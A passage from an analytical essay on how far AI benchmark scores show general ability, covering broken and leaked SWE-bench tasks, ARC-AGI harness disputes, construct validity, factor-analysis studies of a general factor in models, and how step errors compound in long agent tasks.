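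OpenAI put SWE-bench Verified together in 2024, after three engineers had examined each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one problem require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

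The 59.4 per cent is a share of the problems that were hard for o3, not of the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If none of those could be solved honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier, so progress may have slowed because there was little left to gain.

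OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and classed 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 (34.1 per cent) to be broken.

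Some of these faults make a task easier. If the tests check only part of what the description asks for, an incomplete fix can pass. Even on the lower count, only 72.6 per cent of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed some faulty ones. Faulty tasks can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is, and readers can't tell which from the headline score.

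### Leaked answers

A test that requires an unguessable name is useful only for exposing a model that has seen the answer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the web software the problem came from.

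OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark, over 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This is good evidence that some of the problems were in the models' training data, as one would expect when both the problems and the fixes are public. The test doesn't show how many points the models gained from memorization, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

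Keeping the questions secret solves only part of the problem, because a model can also practise on close imitations. This can happen even with the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to reward learning rather than stored knowledge.

### The three versions of ARC

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. People take about 30 seconds to solve one. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, when the best competition entry reached 55.5 per cent.

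Some early entries did well by brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark, built to resist this. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The winning team in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, suspects that frontier models later improved on both versions partly through practice. Such puzzles are easy to generate and check, so a developer could make millions of them and train a model on the solutions. As evidence, the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. Its training data must have included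 a good deal of ARC material, though this doesn't show that anyone trained the model on the private puzzles or set out to beat the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the change was meant to bring in exploration, planning, memory and the choice of goals. The player gets a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a few buttons but no instructions, and has to discover what the buttons do and what counts as winning. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 use different mechanics so that practice on the public ones helps less.

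The scoring compares each system with people, level by level. If a good human player needed 10 actions and the system took 20, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25 per cent for that level. A system that took 100 actions would get 1 per cent. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. A score of 62.7 per cent is not the share of games that a system solved. A score of about 63 per cent could come from a player who finished every level but used 26 per cent more actions than the human standard, or from one who matched that standard but got stuck on some of the late levels.

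The foundation tried each game on ten people and kept it if at least two finished every level, so the claim that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that most people can. Using the records of play, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A score of 100 per cent is therefore well above ordinary human performance, though we can't compare the 48 per cent directly with Astra's results, which come from private and harder games.

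When the benchmark came out, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent, and in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent. On the first version of the benchmark, AI systems took about five years to pass 20 per cent.

### Two harnesses on the same day

Astra's other launch-day score, 99.9 per cent, came from the same private games with a different harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) explains that the benchmark does not specify the harness's design, including whether the model sees raw images, grids of symbols or summaries of objects.

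ARC Prize used two harnesses, called Standard and Provider Adapter. Standard gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and replaces older parts of the record of play with a summary when the record grows too long.

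OpenAI had already argued in July that the simpler setup was unfair. After every move, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the reasoning behind its plan and had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also lost the oldest moves. Switching on the two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text it produced to a sixth. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in its products. The human testers could also remember their thinking from a moment before. By this argument, 62.7 per cent understates Astra's ability because the test took away part of its memory.

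ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The simpler interface also allows a fair comparison between companies. The foundation was already wary of elaborate harnesses after seeing one that researchers had developed with three public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on a further game. Much of the intelligence behind such a result may come from the people who built the harness. That objection is weaker for the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about particular games and worked on almost all the private ones.

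The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter still gave 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than the Standard harness gave at maximum effort. But the headline goes too far. The same two features had lifted Sol to only 38.3 per cent, and on easier games, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the model. The result also complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other part of the adapter presumably produced much of the gain. ARC Prize didn't test the features separately.

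Astra's 99.9 per cent is the better guide to how it would play such games with OpenAI's own software around it, while its 62.7 per cent is better for comparing it with other models. Many news reports, including one by The Next Web, compared the 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still an eightfold increase.

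ARC Prize doesn't infer from either score that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning when Astra saturated it. The games always respond in the same way to the same action and have fixed goals, unlike much of life. The score also doesn't count the computing used to choose each move. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

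### What sixty passes can show

Even a sound, secret and fairly run test covers only the tasks in it. Suppose an agent correctly processes 60 invoices that a company picked at random from last year's. If the agent's true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, and it would be lower still at higher failure rates. The company can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the agent fails on no more than about 5 per cent of such invoices.

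The calculation gives no bound for negotiating with an angry supplier, because the sample contained no negotiations. Adding another 600 invoices to the sample would reduce the uncertainty about invoices but not about negotiation.

The company could instead try ten kinds of task, six times each. If the agent passed all 60, the 5 per cent bound would apply to an even mixture of the ten kinds. For any one kind, though, six passes are weak evidence, because an agent that failed 39 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all six. To conclude more, the company would need a reason to think that success at one kind of task makes success at another more likely, as it would if both depended on a single general ability.

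For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0 per cent used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers were fairly generous about what counted. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1 per cent chose any of their questions at random from a defined range.

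The choice of questions can subtly limit what a benchmark score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use to test models. It forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do very well on it and still struggle with larger numbers.

The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. One expert did the main reading of most papers, and where two read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The percentages describe common practices across a research field, so they can't be used to judge the quality of a particular benchmark, such as FrontierMath.

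### Whether the label fits

A benchmark can have sound questions and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists check for this by testing convergent validity, which is whether tests of the same ability agree with one another, and discriminant validity, which is whether they agree less with tests of different abilities. For example, two bathroom scales should rank a group of people in roughly the same order. If an eye test also ranked them in that order, we would suspect that it was measuring weight.

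In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They excluded four benchmarks that were saturated and four whose results depended too much on the format of the answers, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another. Of the abilities in the study, only summarising was distinct from the others. The researchers also tried to predict which individual questions a model would get right, using either one estimate of its ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate estimate for each. When one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, separate estimates improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

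In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the scoring format mattered more than it should have. A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as well as a shared subject did. Benchmarks graded by another language model formed a separate group, largely regardless of what they were supposed to measure.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how a benchmark's label can mislead readers about what it measures. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores rank models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do.

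Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for a single general ability that might raise all the scores together. The labels may be poor, or the abilities may be distinct but improve together. Either way, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is not good evidence of reasoning as opposed to knowledge. The study also covers only automatically marked tasks with a single exchange, so agreement among its benchmarks is no evidence of performance on long projects.

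Kearns argues that many imperfect mathematics benchmarks should together give a better estimate than one, because their errors tend to cancel out. This is right for errors that vary from one test to the next, such as a wrong answer key, but averaging does not remove a fault that all the tests share. For example, if every benchmark uses short questions with checkable answers, combining them will not show how well a model handles long tasks without checkable answers.

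### Training for one benchmark

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether such training also improves performance on other programming tasks. They used seven public models that other developers had trained on records of agents fixing software faults, which is the kind of task in SWE-bench. This training had raised the models' SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points.

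The researchers then built three new sets of tasks from Django, which supplies 46 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a function from its description, finish a half-written function, or find and repair a damaged one. If the training had taught anything useful about programming, the models should have improved on these tasks. As a less closely related test, the researchers added 341 self-contained problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They compared each model with its version from before the extra training.

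| Task | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function | 6 | 1 |
| Finish a function | 1 | 6 |
| Repair a function | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 18 |

The training seems to have helped slightly with writing functions, where six models gained between 0.3 and 4.7 points. Their scores on the other tasks mostly fell. Skywork-SWE rose from 7.0 to 38.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4 to 41.8 per cent at repairing functions. A smaller model did far worse on every task, partly because it no longer followed instructions about how to present its answers.

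The researchers also trained three copies of each of two models, one copy on each of the three Django tasks. All six copies improved at the task they had practised. In 18 comparisons on other tasks, scores rose in five and fell in 13. Practice at finishing functions raised the larger model's score on that task from 60.2 to 74.7 per cent but cut its score for repairs from 47.4 to 24.5 per cent.

This is fairly strong evidence that a model can gain a lot on one benchmark without improving generally, even on closely related work. It's weaker evidence about models like Astra. The models in the experiment were small, each had one attempt per question, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The tests also ran without an agent harness, although the seven public models had learned to work in one. Shibaev and colleagues accept that frontier models have improved across many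 kinds of programming, and that gains reported on a broad range of benchmarks are better evidence of real progress.

### Success on new benchmarks

Defenders of the scores can reply that all these problems should matter less each year, because models now do well on new benchmarks soon after release. Their best example is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. The games were private and new, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the result. In a smaller example from OpenAI, Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ends.

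This reply is a good answer to the claim that the models only recite, but it's less convincing as evidence of breadth, partly because of when the scores rose. The frontier models available when ARC-AGI-3 appeared scored 0.5 per cent or less. The high scores came from a model released almost six months later, after every developer had seen the format and 25 sample games. The harness also held back the early models, so their low scores exaggerate how badly they coped with something new. But we would expect a quick rise after publication whether models were becoming more general or developers were getting better at preparing for whatever test people were watching. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose almost as quickly, and about 30 per cent of that benchmark turned out to be broken.

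A better test would use a model finished before the benchmark was published and look at its score on the first day. Tasks of a kind that earlier benchmarks had left out would make the test better still, because success on such tasks would be hard to explain by preparation. The new benchmarks that models have mastered so far resemble the old ones in important ways, since a model can attempt them on a computer and a program can mark the result. Doing well on one of these makes a system more likely to do well on the next, but the invoice calculation still applies to the kinds of work that none of them includes.

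## Whether one general ability lies behind many tests

A mathematics score would be good evidence of skill with invoices, contracts and software repairs if the same ability lay behind all of them. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people have such an ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, explains the pattern.

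### How factor analysis works

Spearman's method, factor analysis, starts from a table with a row for each test-taker (here, each AI model) and a column for each test. Researchers first put the tests on a common scale by replacing each score with the number of standard deviations it is above or below that test's average. Then they calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the models stand in exactly the same relative positions on both tests, while 0 means that models that do better on one test don't tend to do better or worse on the other.

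The simplest model of such a table has one factor:

score = loading × general ability + remainder

Each model has a single level of general ability, which applies to every test. Each test has a loading, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly its scores depend on that ability. The remainder of a model's score comes from other factors, such as luck and any skill that matters only for that test.

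If general ability is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with general ability. Suppose mathematics and law correlate at 0.72, mathematics and coding at 0.63, and law and coding at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for law and 0.7 for coding reproduce all three correlations, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that general ability accounts for, which is 81 per cent for mathematics and 49 per cent for coding.

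A fourth test can show that one factor is too few. If debugging correlates with mathematics at 0.54, its loading should be 0.6, and it should correlate with coding at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the measured correlation with coding is 0.65, the two tests must share something besides general ability, and the researchers need a second factor to represent it.

### What a few tests would tell us

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in the test scores of models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Many of the 3,862 models were near-copies, so the researchers removed those with very similar results or names and kept 591. They chose 12 tests to represent reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. In a question from one test, the model reads that a dog is running around to avoid a bath, then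 chooses the most plausible next event.

Every test correlated positively with every other, and Kearns gives the average correlation as 0.73. In people, the average is about 0.45 to 0.50. Twelve tests on a common scale have 12 units of variation in total. If every correlation were 0.73, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, would capture 1 + 11 × 0.73 = 9.03 units, or about 75 per cent.

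Ilić and Gignac's own general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. This is less than the principal component's share, partly because a principal component also includes some variation specific to single tests, and partly because their model assigned some of the shared variation to a second factor, for knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks.

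If all tests correlated equally at 0.73, researchers could infer breadth from a few scores nearly as well as from many. One test would explain 53 per cent of the variation on a new test, the average of three would explain 65 per cent, and the average of 11 would explain 71 per cent. No number of tests could explain more than 73 per cent, because the rest would depend on something specific to the new test. The calculation also assumes that the new test correlates with the old ones as strongly as they correlate with each other.

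Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill a model has acquired by training on similar material. Similarly, a student who has crammed for 12 exams may do well on all of them without being quick to learn a thirteenth subject.

### One factor, three or eight

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites two studies by other researchers that found more factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) among 29 models on 27 tasks. BBQ, the social bias benchmark whose scores behave like reasoning scores, fell under reasoning in that study too. Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

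The number of factors found depends heavily on the rule for deciding which to keep. A component's eigenvalue measures how many tests' worth of variation it accounts for, and Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. But the eigenvalues always average exactly 1, so some will exceed 1 even in a table of random numbers. With 44 tests, a component can also meet the rule while accounting for little more than 2 per cent of the variation.

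Parallel analysis is usually stricter. It keeps only components larger than those normally found in random tables of the same size. In Zhu's data, which cover 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second 0.91, while random tables gave second eigenvalues of up to about 1.57. Both rules therefore kept one factor. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises added complexity, four factors scored best. Another approach adds components until they account for a chosen share of the variation. On Zhu's figures, a target of 75 per cent would keep one component and 90 per cent at least three.

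Even the same rule can lead to different numbers of factors. Kearns applied parallel analysis, which keeps factors stronger than those expected by chance, to 4,395 models and 19 tasks and kept five factors. Chance patterns get weaker as the number of models grows, so weaker factors can pass the test in a large sample.

These studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Psychologists commonly describe human abilities as a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it and narrow skills at the bottom. The abilities of AI models could be arranged the same way. Even in Burnell's study, which found three factors, abilities tended to rise together, with comprehension correlating with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51. When inferring broad ability from test scores, the number of factors matters less than how well existing scores predict new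 scores.

### Size, date or ability

Kearns suspects that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training). Larger models do better at almost everything, so size alone could make unrelated skills rise together. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

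The 19 tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks had in common. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as strong as the correlation between human mental tests.

Kearns then built a statistical model with size as an explicit input and an S-shaped curve connecting ability to scores. Three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation, and Kearns concluded that the general factor had been illusory. But another model in the thesis, with the same curve and no size input, gave almost the same split of 41, 37 and 14 per cent. This weakens the conclusion, because the S-shaped curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems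 to have removed the dominant factor.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a task left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated every model's abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted task to learn how those abilities related to it, and then predicted the top 20 per cent. The average squared error, on a rescaled score, was 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for Kearns's own model. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), but both did much better than size, which suggests that the other tests measure something that size doesn't.

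The predictions varied greatly in accuracy. Kearns's model had an error of 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins but 5.88 on questions about when events could have happened during a day. The left-out tasks also came from the same collection as the others and shared their multiple-choice format and marking program, so success on them is only modest evidence of transfer to new kinds of work.

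Developers of frontier models mostly keep parameter counts private, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The general factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this fall is very uncertain with 96 configurations, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The adjustment also removes real progress, since a newer model may score higher because it is more capable.

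A general factor could remain after all such adjustments even if no single ability lies behind it. Godfrey Thomson made this point about people in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 73 of them at random. Two tests will share about 53 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 53/73, or 0.73, which matches Ilić and Gignac's average.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates g as a statistical summary from g as a cause. He adds some explanations specific to AI: companies train their models on overlapping text, and they design each new model to beat the last on benchmarks they already know. On Thomson's account, scores could still predict performance on a new task that draws on the same 100 skills, but not on a task that draws on different ones.

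### Predicting economic benchmarks

Zhu mainly asked whether ordinary benchmarks can predict results on tests that resemble paid work. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study.

Zhu calls four of the 12 benchmarks economic. GDPval tests models on professional tasks and gives them chess-style ratings based on pairwise comparisons of their work. Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can do jobs by typing commands into a computer. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an agent deals with a simulated customer and must leave the company's records in the state its policies require. The other eight cover areas such as science, coding, long documents and following instructions.

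In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. By the rule Zhu had set in advance, they did not, because parallel analysis still kept a single factor after the adjustment for date. The economic benchmarks did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors. GDPval then loaded 0.84 on what looked like a factor for practical, agent-style work, while CritPt, a benchmark of very hard physics problems, loaded 0.02 on that factor and 0.99 on another. This hints that a narrow test of difficult science may be a poor guide to office work, but the three factors were strongly correlated and no rule had recommended keeping them all.

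In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. Zhu split the configurations into five groups, fitted the method on four and predicted the scores of the fifth, then repeated this for each group.

| Information used | Variation explained on the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| First factor alone | 11% |
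| Average of the other 11 scores | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

Three factors predicted better than the plain average, so Zhu concluded that one number misses something. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared in the linear methods, which fitted the data best, and reversed in two methods based on decision trees. The first factor alone predicted poorly, which is odd given how well the average did. Zhu notes that the estimation method only weakly determines that factor's direction, so the 11 per cent probably reflects the method more than general ability.

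The tests give different results because one is stricter. A pattern counts as a separate factor only if it is larger than anything random scores would usually produce, and the second eigenvalue of 0.91 fell well short of the required 1.57. A pattern improves predictions if it reduces the errors even a little, as long as it does so consistently, so a weak second ability can easily pass this test and fail the stricter one. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information wasn't specifically about economic work.

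For the argument about breadth, the 77 per cent matters more than the four points gained by adding factors, because it shows that a simple average of scores was a good guide to how models compared on work-like tasks. But the prediction for each economic benchmark could use the other three, so the result does not show whether academic scores alone predict practical work. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a stricter test. The method also underestimated Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off by more than a standard deviation on GDPval, and noticeably overestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

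Results like these make it reasonable to summarise models with one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability lies above or below the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. Zhu cites a scale of this kind by Anson Ho and colleagues that covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method assumes that capability has one dimension, so a rising index can't show that it does, and a model that was very good at mathematics but very bad at coding would still get a single middling number.

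### Puzzle scores and practical work

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that tests of abstract intelligence predict practical performance. They compared models' scores on the first two versions of the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between rival models' answers. They also compared the puzzle scores with performance at answering science questions, picking out names and other items from text, and programming. The models that did best on the puzzles were not reliably the best on the other measures.

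The paper relies mainly on graphs and gives no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to say how weak the link is. People may also prefer an answer on LMArena for its tone or layout, so a low rating needn't mean low ability. The finding is compatible with Zhu's, because the ARC puzzles were not among Zhu's 12 benchmarks, and a broad average can predict practical work well even if one unusual puzzle test does not.

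Dhar and colleagues prefer to measure a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks rather than ask whether it has intelligence. They illustrate this with engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But the story assumes, as Goldfeder and colleagues did in their case for specialists, that one skill doesn't help with another.

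Their statistical argument is more useful but needs a correction. They claim that the error in an estimate of general performance shrinks with the total number of questions across all tasks. But an earlier step in their proof includes an error term that shrinks only with the number of tasks, and their final formula omits it without explanation. The term should stay because more questions on the same tasks give no information about other tasks, just as a company learns nothing about negotiation from 600 more invoices.

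### Where the inference stops

Models that do better on one test can also do better on another while all doing badly on the second. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 per cent in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 per cent in bookkeeping. The correlation is 1, but all three are useless as bookkeepers. Putting scores on a common scale hides this because it discards each test's average. In Zhu's data, most scores on CritPt and many on τ³-Banking were near the bottom of the range, yet both benchmarks correlated positively with all the others.

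In earlier work with Eva Szodorai, Gignac proposed that AGI should mean the tendency of abilities to rise together, rather than a human level of ability. People of low and high ability alike have general intelligence under this definition, and Gignac accepts that a collection of weak programs could have it too. The definition is coherent, but a system that met it might be unable to do any of the work that Brockman or OpenAI's charter referred to.

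Predicting a model's score on a task requires other models' scores on that task as well as a general factor. Zhu's method could predict a model's GDPval rating only because it had seen other models' GDPval ratings, and Kearns needed the lower scores on each left-out task to predict the higher ones. Such results can substitute for testing another model directly, with some error. If no model has attempted a task, there is no data to show how general ability translates into success on it. Predictions for the best models are riskier because they extend a trend beyond the scores that established it. In Kearns's experiment, the average error was about a third higher for the top scores than for those used to fit the method.

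The size of the factor also depends on which models researchers compare. Krakauer divided models by release date and examined four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64 per cent among models released from September 2024, when developers began training them to reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign that models are specialising, but accepts that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still had a dominant factor, whose share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The share describes how the models being compared differ from one another, so it isn't a fixed property of AI.

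Most importantly for breadth, a factor covers only the kinds of task in the table. Zhu removed the one benchmark that used images as well as text, because too few models had scores on it. Nobody could have included a test of moving a robot arm, since most of the models have no way to control one. An employer who hires someone based on a written exam can assume that the new employee can open a door and pick up a cup, because almost everyone who sits such exams can. Even strong correlations among written tests don't justify the same assumption about a language model.

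Even so, the general factor has kept extending to new kinds of text and software task. The scores Ilić and Gignac downloaded in March 2024 came from tests of common sense, school mathematics and academic subjects. Zhu's included tests of agents that operate computers, handle bank customers and produce professional documents, and the average correlation was 0.79. The factor wasn't confined to exam questions, since the models that did best on them also tended to do best on these newer tasks. The studies used different models and different measures of correlation, so they don't show that the factor has grown stronger.

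One reason for this success may be that companies train each new model on mathematics, code, documents and computer use together. Shibaev and colleagues found that small models given extra training in a single kind of programming often improved at it but got worse at closely related tasks. Part of the general factor may therefore reflect the breadth of the training rather than an ability that carries over from one task to another by itself. If so, scores on existing benchmarks should still predict performance well on the next office task that developers decide to train for, but much less well on tasks outside that training.

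## Whether success on single tasks adds up to long work

An office task is usually part of a longer job. To prepare a company's annual accounts, someone has to collect the invoices, convert foreign currencies, chase missing receipts and check the total against the bank statement. A system could score well on each of these tasks and still produce unusable accounts, because one wrong exchange rate carries through to the final figure. People who infer general intelligence from task scores assume that such failures are rare, or that they will become rare as the scores improve.

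### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To complete 80 per cent of such jobs, it would have to get each step right about 99.8 per cent of the time, since the hundredth root of 0.8 is 0.9978.

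The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, while one at 99.9 per cent has an even chance of completing 693. The second agent can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success, but on a benchmark of single steps the two would score less than a point apart and the benchmark would look saturated.

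An agent can do better than this in real work, because it can notice and repair its mistakes. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can read the error message and try again. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, only 0.1 per cent of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. But the agent can only repair mistakes that it can detect, and some are harder to detect than a crash. An error in an exchange rate, for instance, can go unnoticed because the accounts still add up.

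Mistakes can also do more damage in real work than on a benchmark. A benchmark gives the agent a clean start on every task, with the right files and complete instructions. At step 60 of a job, the agent starts from whatever it produced in the previous 59. If it misread the client's request at step 3, it may do the later steps competently but for the wrong purpose. If it doesn't notice until step 90, it has to redo most of the job. Long work also includes steps that single tasks leave out, such as deciding what to do next and recognising when the job is finished.

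Success on long work also depends on whether mistakes are spread out or bunched together. Suppose an agent does jobs of 100 steps each. It makes no mistakes in nine jobs out of ten, but the tenth uses software it doesn't understand, and there it gets one step in ten wrong. It still gets 99 per cent of steps right on average, and it completes 90 per cent of its jobs. If the mistakes were spread randomly across all the jobs, it would complete only about 37 per cent. Agents with the same score on single steps can therefore perform very differently on long work, and the only way to find out how they perform is to give them long tasks.

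### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has done the most to measure this. For each model, it estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Most headlines report the 50 per cent horizon.

Almost all the tasks involve software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original suite combined 66 single steps, which take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, with much longer projects so that METR could put very weak and very strong models on one scale. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the long projects, in which the agent has to write a program that processes payments and avoids duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones and in different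 currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and METR's data give the human time as 23 hours and 37 minutes.

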